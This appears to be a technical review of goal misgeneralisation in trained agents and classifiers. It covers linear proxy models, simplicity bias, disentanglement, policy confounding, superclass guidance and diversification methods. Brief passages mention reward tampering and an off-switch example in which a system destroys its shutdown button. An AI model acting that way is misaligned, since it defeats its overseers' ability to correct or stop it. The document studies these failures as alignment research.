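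Armstrong restated the case in 2026, in *Value generalisation theory of change*. Goals such as "save lives" refer to features of an agent's model of the world rather than to the underlying physics, so a large enough change in the model can leave them undefined. He argues that most known ways for an AI system to go wrong are failures to extend a goal correctly, including reward tampering, in which the system takes control of its own reward signal, and Goodhart problems, in which a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises it. The grouping is plausible, but problems that fit the same description may still need different remedies. The programme is also still largely a plan. In August 2026, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice* (Armstrong, 2026) listed solutions to its three components among the things that a small research team would produce.

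### Why a proxy can end up in control

A small linear model shows how training can favour a proxy even when the features are already separate. The model predicts reward as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is $k$ if the agent reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The two events always coincide in training, so the only training inputs are $(0,0)$ with reward 0 and $(1,k)$ with reward 1. Any weights that satisfy $w_1 + kw_2 = 1$ fit both perfectly.

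Suppose the weights start at zero and training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. The input $(0,0)$ never changes them, and the input $(1,k)$ can only add multiples of $(1,k)$. The weights therefore end at the one multiple of $(1,k)$ that fits the data:

$$w = \frac{(1,\,k)}{1+k^2}.$$

Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest norm, meaning they are closest to zero. The coin alone now scores $1/(1+k^2)$ and the end of the level alone scores $k^2/(1+k^2)$. At $k=3$ the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so the model has in effect learned to value the end of the level. At $k=1$ both are 0.5, and at $k=\tfrac{1}{3}$ the coin scores 0.9. The coin and the end of the level had their own coordinates in all three cases, but their relative scale determined how much the model valued each. That scale might reflect only how many pixels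 each takes up on the screen.

Experiments have found a similar and sometimes stronger effect in deep networks, which are not linear. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predicted the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. A single cut separated the two classes along the simple feature, while along a complex one the classes occupied alternating bands, so five bands required four cuts. The researchers tested whether a trained network used a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the examples and checking whether the predictions changed.

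Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling all the complex features together made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The same thing happened with pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

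The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In one data set it could classify only 95 per cent of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new examples. The same kinds of network learned the complex features, and scored 100 per cent, only when the simple one was removed. Combining the answers of several independently trained networks did not help, because the combination still depended only on the simple feature.

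This is good evidence that a simple proxy can completely displace an intended feature, though it doesn't show how often that happens outside constructed data. A referee's report published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, mentions other reviewers' concerns about overly broad claims. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such research used partly artificial data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Their own definition applies to networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has a comparable way to count the pieces in "coin" and "rightwards" for an agent that plays CoinRun.

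The blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) conjectures that agents also adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. The authors reason that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. In a space of three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to land on the surface. The authors did not test the idea. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions.

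The linear model supports the reader's suggestion. At $k=3$, solutions that rely almost entirely on the coin and solutions that rely almost entirely on the proxy (the end of the level) take up equally long stretches of the line $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, so counting solutions gives no reason to expect one over the other. But each training step changes the proxy's weight three times as much as the coin's, and the proxy's input is also three times as large, so the proxy's share of the prediction grows nine times as fast. Once the prediction is correct, the weights stop changing and the imbalance remains.

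### Colour, shape and the red channel

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) complicates the idea that agents prefer the simplest feature. It uses more than 1,000 agents to follow up the maze test by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the maze image before the agent received it erased the line in about half of the levels they checked, but erased the gem in only about 20 per cent. In many levels, the agent could not have seen the red line.

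The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which changed the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

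The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores an image. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. An agent could detect a yellow line from the red channel alone or the green channel alone. A green line has no red in it, so an agent that relies on red would go to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on green can detect both objects, and may prefer the line because it has the same shape as the training goal. A preference that looks like "shape over colour" may therefore come from an arbitrary choice between two colour channels. In mazes with a black background, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

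The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected no misgeneralisation, but when those agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. The researchers have no explanation for this. They say their maze may be too uniform for agents to learn meaningful general features, and they would expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

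The study supports the premise that proxies cause the failure, but its results make it hard to predict which proxy a model will learn. The linear model is similarly unpredictable if its weights start at random values instead of zero. With $k=1$, neither feature has an advantage. Starting from $(0.6, -0.6)$, gradient descent ends at $(1.1, -0.1)$ and the model values the coin. Starting from $(-0.6, 0.6)$, it ends at $(-0.1, 1.1)$ and the model values the end of the level. Both solutions fit the training data exactly.

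Testing a few agents may also miss rare outcomes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating the maze competently.

### Separating the intended feature

The colour channels are a problem for the second premise. Designers would naturally try to separate colour from shape, but an agent that relies on the red channel uses neither colour nor shape as a person understands them. A method that separates features needs some way to decide where to divide them.

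Armstrong's answer is that the new, unlabelled data can show which features to separate, so nobody has to list them in advance. In the AXRP interview, he describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros have the label "zero" and two ones have the label "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of features. The useful division is between top and bottom if later unlabelled pictures combine a zero with a one, and between left and right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

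This is the best argument for the second premise, and the simplicity-bias experiments give it some support, since networks learned the complex features once the simple one was gone. The experiments also raise the objection that if training with the proxy present leaves a network completely insensitive to the intended feature, the network may contain nothing to separate, and researchers would have to train it further or start again. Armstrong's method also requires data in which the features already diverge. A system that first encounters such data during deployment may act on the wrong goal before anyone has generated an alternative.

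Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right goal onto the list of candidates than to choose it from the list. Suppose a system trains on videos of happy people. "Make videos of happy people" fits the data best, but he expects "make people happy" to be among the next best explanations for any system with a good model of the world. It certainly fits better than goals about stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If the system has narrowed the candidates to those two, he says, most of the problem is solved. He strongly believes this but says he has not proved it.

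### How much information the choice requires

When there are only two candidate goals, one answer is enough to choose between them. In the CoinRun work, a person settled the goal with one yes-or-no choice. The linear model can also be corrected with one labelled example. Adding $(1,0)$ with reward 1, which represents a coin away from the end of the level, forces the weights to $(1,0)$. These cases support the third premise only under strong restrictions on which goals are possible.

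Suppose instead that $n$ yes-or-no features always coincide in training and that the goal could be any rule that combines them. The training data cover two combinations, the one with every feature present and the one with every feature absent. A rule can give either answer for each of the other $2^n-2$ combinations, so the number of rules that fit is

$$2^{\,2^n-2}.$$

This gives the four rules described earlier for two features, and 64 for three. Each yes-or-no label at best halves the number of rules, so singling out one rule takes $2^n-2$ labels, one for every new combination. If designers know that the goal is exactly one of the features, they need far fewer labels. They can present a case that contains half of the remaining candidate features, and the correct label rules out either that half or the other.

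| Features that always coincide | Rules that fit | Labels needed if any rule is possible | Labels needed if the goal is a single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 14 | 2 |
| 10 | about $4.5\times10^{307}$ | 1,022 | 4 |

The last two columns differ only in what the designers assume. The claim of "little extra information" is therefore true once someone has already supplied a lot of information by ruling out nearly all the combinations. A weaker assumption, that adding a feature can never turn a yes into a no, helps less and leaves 18 of the 64 rules for three features.

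Filan questions Armstrong about where such assumptions come from. He points out that the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, keeps growing, so the world is always entering a state that no training data have covered. Any goal could in principle change when the chain reaches a certain length. He asks whether models are therefore splintering all the time. Armstrong agrees that they are and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but says the number of useful and acceptable ones is not.

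Filan then asks about someone who wants a high bank balance. One candidate extrapolation of this goal is to want the balance high until the chain reaches a given length and low afterwards. This resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless the person's behaviour pointed to one. When Filan asks how a program would do this, Armstrong suggests averaging over the candidates, so that strange departures in opposite directions cancel out. Filan objects that wanting something and wanting its opposite also cancel out, which would leave the system indifferent to everything.

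The counting example shows that Filan's objection is correct if all rules have equal weight. For any new situation, the rules that fit the training data form pairs whose members differ only in their output for that situation. Exactly half of the rules therefore output yes, so the average is one half everywhere outside the training data. Averaging can guide behaviour only if some rules start with more weight than others.

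Armstrong accepts that this is the ordinary problem of induction, the problem of justifying conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. He proposes basing the weights partly on simplicity, though he does not want to rely on it too heavily. He would also use the knowledge that people's other values do not suddenly reverse, and that people would mostly say they don't want them to. This is a reasonable answer, but it requires the system to have a good deal of information about human values before it asks its first question. Relying on simplicity is also a problem when the proxy is simpler than the intended feature, because the same preference for simplicity may have caused the original failure.

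A method can ask a person to label the inputs on which its candidates disagree, but Armstrong describes asking people as a stopgap for current systems. *Value generalisation theory of change* explains that a person could not judge a list of the expected positions of atoms, even an accurate one, so the system has to summarise. Deciding which details belong in the summary already requires some understanding of what the person values. In a maze, a picture of a gem and a line is enough for a person to judge. For an outcome unlike anything people have met, the person's answer may depend on how the system describes it.

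### Serving every candidate at once

A cautious policy pursues all the candidate goals instead of choosing between them. In CoinRun, the agent would pick up the coin and then go to the end of the level, if it could do both. This takes a little longer, but it achieves what the designers wanted without anyone telling the agent which goal was right.

The drawback grows when candidate rules conflict. If the policy acts only where every rule that fits the training data allows it, it acts only when all the features are present together. It never does anything contrary to the intended goal, but it also gains nothing from the new situations. For example, reaching a coin away from the end of the level would not count as a success.

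Armstrong mentions a softer version in the AXRP interview, which adds the logarithms of the candidate rewards. With two candidates, the policy maximises

$$\log R_1 + \log R_2.$$

The logarithm makes each further gain in a reward count for less than the one before, and it falls without limit as a reward approaches zero, so the policy never abandons a candidate completely. Suppose the policy divides a fixed budget between the two rewards, and each reward equals the share it receives. The best split is half each. With $m$ candidates, the intended one receives $1/m$ of the budget, which is less than 2 per cent if there are 64. A worthless candidate receives as much as the intended one, so the list still needs to be filtered even when the policy is cautious.

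Some candidate goals cannot be combined. Armstrong says that a goal of making paperclips would combine easily with human flourishing, since a large enough world has room for plenty of both, but that a goal of increasing suffering would not, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. He calls conservative combination a placeholder and accepts that it fails for directly opposed values. It is most useful when the candidates are few and compatible, which is also when asking a person is easiest.

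### Tying behaviour to the feature

A straightforward argument for the fourth premise is that once designers have a reward that depends on the intended feature, they can use the training methods that already produce competent agents. A reader of Armstrong's post *Value generalisation 2* asked how anyone could verify that an AI system's actions meet its moral goals. Armstrong replied that researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that the system extends human values at least as well as a person would, and then make those extended values its goals. He pointed to existing research on giving reinforcement-learning agents goals they are uncertain about. He assumed that a reliable test exists, and he said little about whether an agent trained on the right reward ends up pursuing it, which the original CoinRun agents did not.

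Optimisation creates another difficulty. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that a system searching for high scores will be drawn to unusual situations in which its formal goal differs from the intended one. If the goal depends on a coin detector, the system may find things other than coins that trigger it. Armstrong gives an example from his earlier work on making an AI system indifferent to being turned off. Such a system would not try to stop anyone from pressing the off button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. The system would then have the narrow property its designers specified, but they would still lose the ability to turn it off.

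Later training can also undo the tie. In the linear model with $k=3$, suppose designers have corrected the weights to $(1,0)$, so that only the coin counts. They then train the model further on the original levels, where the coin is always at the end, but double the reward to 2. Gradient descent again adds a multiple of $(1,3)$, and the weights become $(1.1, 0.3)$. The coin alone now scores 1.1 and the end of the level alone scores 0.9, so the proxy accounts for nine tenths of the increase.

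Even with the reward unchanged, the correction may not last. Many training procedures include a small penalty on large weights. With this penalty, long enough training on the original levels would return the weights to about $(0.1, 0.3)$, almost exactly their values before the correction. Designers could prevent this by including, throughout training, a correctly labelled example in which the coin is away from the end of the level.

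## Training networks to keep correlated factors apart

The β-VAE and similar methods penalise statistical dependence between coordinates, so they tend to mix a proxy with the intended feature when the two are correlated. Researchers have measured this effect and tried conditions weaker than independence. Many of their tests change only colours or backgrounds, so a good score may show more stable perception without showing that the system pursues a different goal.

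### The cost of separating dependent factors

Suppose that a set of pictures shows people whose height $c_1$ and foot length $c_2$ are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation $r$. A variational autoencoder compares its latents with a fixed distribution in which they are independent. If one latent stands for height and another for foot length, the model therefore expects tall people with small feet far more often than they occur. The average log-probability that it gives to the pictures falls short of the best possible value by at least the mutual information between the factors,

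$$I(c_1;c_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2),$$

which is about 1.16 nats per picture at $r = 0.95$. A model can avoid this loss by mixing the factors. The combinations

$$u_1=\frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}, \qquad u_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

are independent and have variance 1, so they match the fixed distribution exactly. The first is overall size, and the second is how far a person's height departs from what their feet would suggest.

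Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this. If the true factors are dependent but the model's latents are independent, and a smooth one-to-one map connects the two, the model can match the data distribution only by mixing the factors. This is worse than in Locatello's theorem, where the factors are independent and the separated solution fits the data as well as the mixed ones.

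The proof does not cover the extra penalties used in practical methods, which might overcome this preference. To test this, Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models with six methods on three data sets of artificial pictures, including 3D Shapes, and made one pair of factors in each data set vary together. They scored each pair of factors by how hard it was to separate in the latents. In 3D Shapes, object size and orientation scored 0.38 when most strongly correlated, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Their score fell to 0.13 with the weakest correlation and 0.08 with none. In the model with the best overall disentanglement score, one latent encoded size and orientation growing together and another encoded small departures from that pattern, much like $u_1$ and $u_2$. The effect was smaller in the other two data sets, where the strongly correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20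 against medians of 0.13 and 0.16.

A little extra information removed much of the mixing. When the researchers used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear regression from the two mixed latents to the true factors, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. They also trained models on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor, without labelling which one. These models often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs followed the correlation, which usually kept changes in size or orientation small. Both methods need an incomplete correlation, so they would not work on the original CoinRun levels.

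### New combinations of familiar factors

A coin in the middle of a level is a new combination of familiar things, since the agent has seen both coins and the middle of levels. An early hope was that disentangled representations would help networks deal with such combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, using pictures of white shapes on a black background. They left every picture of a square in the right half of the frame out of the training data, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. They then had the trained networks rebuild pictures of squares on the right.

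The networks failed however well their latents separated the factors. Those with mixed latents tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with better separation drew the most similar shape they had seen there. The researchers also trained a decoder with the true factors as input, which is perfect disentanglement, and it failed too. The networks passed an easier test, in which the researchers divided each of the five factors into three ranges and removed only one of the 243 resulting combinations. They passed whether their latents were mixed or separated, so they may have relied on similar pictures in the training set.

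A decoder that draws badly would not matter much to someone who only wants to read off the shape, so Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the encoder in a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*. They trained networks to combine two pictures, for example taking the shape from one and everything else from the other. The resulting latents separated the factors very well. But when the encoder received a square on the right, it shifted the square's encoding towards positions that training pictures already occupied. The same happened with coloured pills in 3D Shapes and, to a lesser degree, with pictures of a robot arm. Designers who tied a system's behaviour to the shape coordinate would therefore get wrong readings in exactly the situations where shape and position no longer went together.

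Träuble and colleagues had more encouraging results with size and orientation. Their model mixed these two factors but still correctly rebuilt pictures with combinations that never appeared in training. The results may differ because the studies used different factors. All the failures that Montero and colleagues found in the follow-up involved shape, which was not in any of the correlated pairs that Träuble and colleagues tested. Size and orientation also have a natural order that a network can extend.

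Later research has not settled whether disentanglement helps networks generalise. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests models that divide a picture into its parts, following the suggestion that the earlier networks failed because they did not. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites some work that found no necessary connection between disentanglement and generalisation, and some that found a benefit in specific settings.

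### Independence given the past

An agent acting in an environment observes it over time, which gives the agent information that a set of separate pictures lacks. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use this information to replace the requirement that features be independent with a weaker one. Two features may be correlated, as long as neither adds information about the other once the recent past is known.

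The conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ given $C$ is

$$I(X;Y\mid C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)}\right].$$

It measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows $C$, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $C$. Let $z_t^n$ be coordinate $n$ of the agent's encoding at time $t$, let $z_t^{-n}$ be all the other coordinates, and let $a_{t-1}$ be the previous action. For every coordinate, the method tries to minimise

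$$I\big(z_t^n;\,z_t^{-n}\mid z_{t-1}^n,\,a_{t-1}\big).$$

Suppose a simulated robot has one of two bodies with equal probability. The first body is blue in 95 per cent of episodes and green in the rest, and the second has the reverse proportions. Body and colour then share about 0.71 bits of information, so a penalty on ordinary mutual information would count against an encoding that separates them perfectly. But the robot's colour doesn't change during an episode, so once its earlier colour is known, its body gives no further information about its current colour. The mutual information conditional on the earlier colour is therefore zero, and a penalty on it would not count against the perfect encoding.

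Conditioning on the action alone would not be enough, because knowing an action creates a dependence between the features that led to it. If a driver brakes only for red lights and pedestrians, someone who knows that the driver braked at a green light can infer that there was a pedestrian, even if the two causes are generally unrelated. Including the earlier value of one feature removes this dependence. Strictly, the argument requires the whole history of the feature and of the agent's actions, but Dunion and colleagues use only the last step because longer histories made the task harder to learn in their experiments.

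The condition is weak for factors that stay fixed during an episode. A coordinate that mixes body and colour is also constant, so its previous value determines its present one and the penalty is again zero. In this idealised case, the penalty can't separate two fixed factors, but it can discourage mixing a fixed factor with a moving one. If one coordinate combined colour with the angle of a pole and another gave the angle alone, the second would show how far the pole had just moved, which would help predict the first and so raise the penalty. The penalty may also count against a correct encoding. The length of a pole affects how it swings, so some conditional dependence may remain between length and angle even when they are encoded separately.

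Conditional mutual information is difficult to calculate directly for an encoding with 56 coordinates, so the method estimates it by shuffling. For each coordinate, it takes a sample from a batch of 128 and finds the five other samples whose previous value and previous action are most similar. It keeps the coordinate and replaces the other 55 with those of one of these neighbours. The shuffled sample has roughly the same past as the original, but shuffling removes the present link between the coordinate and the others.

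A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish genuine samples from shuffled ones. The encoder learns to make its genuine samples look shuffled, while also learning from the reward as usual. If even a good discriminator can't distinguish them, the coordinate's past explains any link between it and the others. The procedure increased running time by 67 per cent on average.

### Robots whose bodies match their colours

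Dunion and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, spinning an object with a finger, and standing on one leg. Each task had two bodies, for example a narrow cart with a long pole and a wide cart with a short one, and each body needed its own way of moving. Each body appeared in its usual colour in 95 per cent of training episodes. One test reversed the proportions, and another made both colours equally likely for each body.

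They added their method to SVEA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on randomly altered copies of its images to become less sensitive to appearance. They compared the combination with SVEA alone and with three other methods. TED separates features but assumes they are independent, CURL rewards similar encodings for altered copies of one image, and DrQ also trains on altered images. The table gives the scores out of 1,000 immediately after the reversal, averaged over five training runs.

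| Method | Cart and pole | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with the conditional penalty | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA alone | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| SVEA with TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |
| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |

Across both kinds of test, the method raised SVEA's score by an average of 77 per cent. The score for the cart and pole more than tripled, while the hopper's rose by about a fifth, an increase smaller than the standard error of 171 for SVEA alone. The method also improved performance before any change in the colours. SVEA had learned the rare combinations of body and colour badly, and the reversal made those combinations common.

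Further tests with the cart and pole support using a conditional penalty. An unconditional penalty did worse both before and after the reversal. So did a version given the true factors as labels, a result the researchers attribute to the extra classifiers it had to train. In the reversal test, the method coped well with correlations up to about 0.9 and still helped at 0.99, though it performed worse there. The researchers did not report a test with a complete correlation. The few exceptions to the correlation in training may matter a great deal, because the penalty alone cannot separate two fixed factors and the reward gives the agent a reason to distinguish the bodies when colour is misleading.

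These agents suffered a loss of capability, in the sense used earlier, rather than having the wrong goal. The task and reward were the same for both bodies, but an agent that relied on colour used the movements suited to one body while controlling the other. The method made the agent better at recognising its own body, and an image analysis suggested that some coordinates had come to respond mainly to the length of the pole. It also raised the average score from 220 to 692 across 216 colours that the agents had never seen. These results are good evidence of steadier perception, but a test of goals would need two objects that the agent could pursue separately, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun.

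### Correlations that an agent creates by its habits

In the robot experiments, the researchers put the correlation into the environment. An agent can also create one through its own regular behaviour, which researchers call policy confounding. Suau (2025) explains it in *Breaking Habits* with a corridor of seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at position 2 and must collect a key near the beginning of the corridor, then open a door at the far end. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing without it, and loses 0.01 for each step. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key.

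Once the agent has learned to fetch the key first, it always has the key when it reaches position 6, so it can ignore the key and treat "position 6" as a signal to go right. This works until a test starts the agent at position 6 without the key. The agent then heads for the door and earns nothing. The correlation is present even when the agent moves at random, in which case it has the key 83 per cent of the time when it is at position 6.

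The training method affects how strongly the agent learns such a habit. Policy-gradient methods, which include Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjust the probability of each action the agent tried in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value, $Q$, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, or the action's advantage, $A = Q - V$, where $V$ is the average value of the agent's situation. Programmers usually prefer the advantage because it makes training less noisy. Suau argues that it also weakens policy confounding.

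Suppose that the network represents only the agent's position, so that having the key and lacking it look the same. $V$ is then an average over both cases. Let $P$ be the probability, given the position, of one particular case and action, such as having the key and moving right. Let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average value of all the other cases and actions at that position. Then $V = PQ + (1-P)\tilde{Q}$, and subtracting this from $Q$ gives

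$$A = (1-P)\,(Q-\tilde{Q}).$$

The factor $1-P$ shrinks the scores of common experiences and leaves those of rare ones almost unchanged. The next table shows the scores for moving right at position 6 under two policies, which choose the best action 50% and 90% of the time.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Value with key | Advantage with key | Value without key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
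| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

An agent that trains on values strengthens "go right at position 6" by the full amount every time it arrives with the key. When it arrives without the key and goes right, the score is 0, so the mistake doesn't change the policy. When it trains on advantages, repeating the habit strengthens the better policy by almost nothing, and a single mistake counts more than 160 times as much as a success.

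This helps only if the agent makes the mistake, and under the better policy it almost never reaches position 6 without the key. The two scores also lead to the same update on average, but they differ in the limited batches that real training uses, where every sample of position 6 may come from an agent that has the key.

Suau tested the idea in three small grid worlds with two training algorithms. Agents that trained on advantages did well in the original worlds and in versions that forced them off their usual paths, while agents that trained on values did badly in the altered versions. The agents that trained on advantages also changed their actions more than the others when Suau changed only whether they had the key. Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch, and in the corridor this removed the benefit. In two of the three worlds, larger batches helped the agents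 that trained on values.

This result is closer to a corrected goal than the robot results are. An agent that walks competently to a locked door without its key behaves as though its goal were to reach the door, while the better-trained agent's behaviour depends on the key. The environment already supplied position and key as separate numbers, so the agent didn't need to disentangle them. The two agents differed in how much each experience affected the policy during training. Reweighting experiences would not have fixed the original CoinRun agent, because its training levels contained no exceptions to amplify. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments and says that advantages do not guarantee that an agent will rely on the right causes.

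### Telling the network what kind of thing to classify

When a correlation is complete, designers have to supply information that the labelled examples lack. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) supply it with a single word, the name of the superclass, which is a category that contains all the classes in the task. In their example, every waterbird is photographed on water and every landbird on land, so the labels 0 and 1 would be the same if the task were to classify the background. The superclass "bird" shows that the task is to classify the birds rather than the scenery.

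Their method trains a β-VAE and divides its latents into two groups, one meant to hold information about the bird and the other everything else. Each group feeds its own classifier, which learns to predict the label. To guide the split, the researchers use CLIP, an existing model that relates pictures to text. With a prompt such as "a bird", they compute a map of the parts of a photograph that CLIP responds to. Training then pushes the first classifier to rely on those parts and the second on the rest. The researchers discard the second classifier after training.

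They judged the result by worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it is least accurate. The background matched the bird in about 95 per cent of the training photographs in one version of the data, and in all of them in the other. The comparisons include methods that receive a label for each combination and methods that do not.

| Method | 95 per cent match | Complete match |
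|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| Best competing method without group labels | 86.5 | 62.1 |
| Best competing method with group labels | 89.7 | 57.0 |
| Superclass guidance | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary training with the background removed | 85.6 | 83.0 |

Several other methods do better than superclass guidance when the match is incomplete. Some even beat a classifier that never sees a background, which Liu and colleagues think may mean that researchers have tuned methods too closely to this data set. When the match is complete, those methods have no exceptions to reweight and lose most of their advantage. Superclass guidance loses less than 5 points and comes within about 3 points of the classifier that never sees a background.

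The method also did well on the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which several breeds share several backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.9 per cent, against 54.1 for the best competitor that used group labels. Replacing the word "dog" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by 4.8 points on average. On a different set of dog pictures, accuracy first rose and then fell as the researchers increased the strength of the β-VAE's penalty, so more disentanglement was not always better.

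These results are about as close to a corrected goal as a classifier can get, since its answers now depend much more on the bird even though no training label required that. But the information about which feature was intended came from outside the β-VAE. The designers knew that the task was about birds, and CLIP had learned from other data what birds look like.

The word "bird" also leaves a good deal undecided. If every waterbird in the training photographs were white, it would give no reason to ignore colour. Liu and colleagues' theoretical analysis recommends keeping every correlated feature that belongs to the superclass, because the designers don't know which of them will remain reliable. The cost is extra error from noise. In the simplest case of their linear model, with one number for each feature and equal variances, using two features with correlation $\rho$ when only one is needed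 multiplies that error by

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is about 20 at $\rho = 0.95$ and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. This is a reasonable price if the alternative is to rely wholly on the wrong feature, but it means that a proxy within the superclass stays in use.

Like Chew and Wang's attention reweighting, the method works best when the intended feature and the proxy occupy different parts of an image. In CoinRun, a prompt such as "a coin" might direct a network's attention away from the wall. Such a prompt would be less useful against a habit of moving right, because that habit isn't tied to a region of the screen.

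## Training several classifiers that disagree

Superclass guidance works only if designers can name the kind of thing to classify before training starts. Diversification lets them wait until they have trained several classifiers and then keep the one that relies on the intended feature.

Three methods, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, work this way. Each needs a labelled source set, in which the intended feature and the proxy may always coincide, and an unlabelled target set, in which they sometimes differ. The classifiers all learn to predict the source labels, while an extra loss makes their predictions differ on the target set. The classifier to keep is then chosen by a person or by using a few extra labels.

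The methods differ mainly in how much disagreement they encourage. The right amount depends on the mix rate, the share of target inputs for which the candidate concepts imply different labels. In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the mix rate is 0.1 if a tenth of the target pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

### DivDis and independent answers

Lee and colleagues named DivDis after its two stages, "diversify" and "disambiguate". It uses one network with a shared body and several small output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a classifier. The simplest way to make two heads differ would be to reward opposite answers. Lee and colleagues rejected this because a head that reverses another head's answers on the target set can still depend on the same feature. They instead push the answers towards statistical independence by minimising the mutual information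 between them,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the estimated share of target inputs for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$. The sum is zero when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent. It is also zero if one head predicts the same label for every target input, so an optional second penalty pushes each head's label frequencies towards an expected distribution, usually that of the source labels.

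These two penalties supply the further assumption needed to separate colour from shape in the example of red cubes and blue spheres. Suppose the target set contains all four combinations of colour and shape equally often. The classifiers "red" and "cube" then share no information, and each outputs "yes" half the time. The classifiers "red and cube" and "red or cube" share 0.12 bits and output "yes" 25 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. Both penalties are therefore lower for "red" and "cube", the pair that designers want.

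### D-BAT and opposite answers

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, chose the option that Lee and colleagues had rejected. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate networks one after another. The first learns from the labels in the ordinary way. The second learns from the same labels while also minimising, for each target input,

$$\mathcal{A} = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

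where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to answer 0, and so on. The quantity in brackets is the chance that the two networks would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Training both networks at once proved unstable.

The researchers justify maximal disagreement with a worst-case argument. They assume that some ideal classifier is correct on both the source set and the target set. This classifier fits the source labels, so its disagreement with the first network cannot exceed the largest disagreement possible for a classifier that fits those labels. Training a second network to disagree as much as possible while fitting the labels therefore estimates how wrong the first could be. The researchers hope that classifiers spread out in this way will include one close to the ideal.

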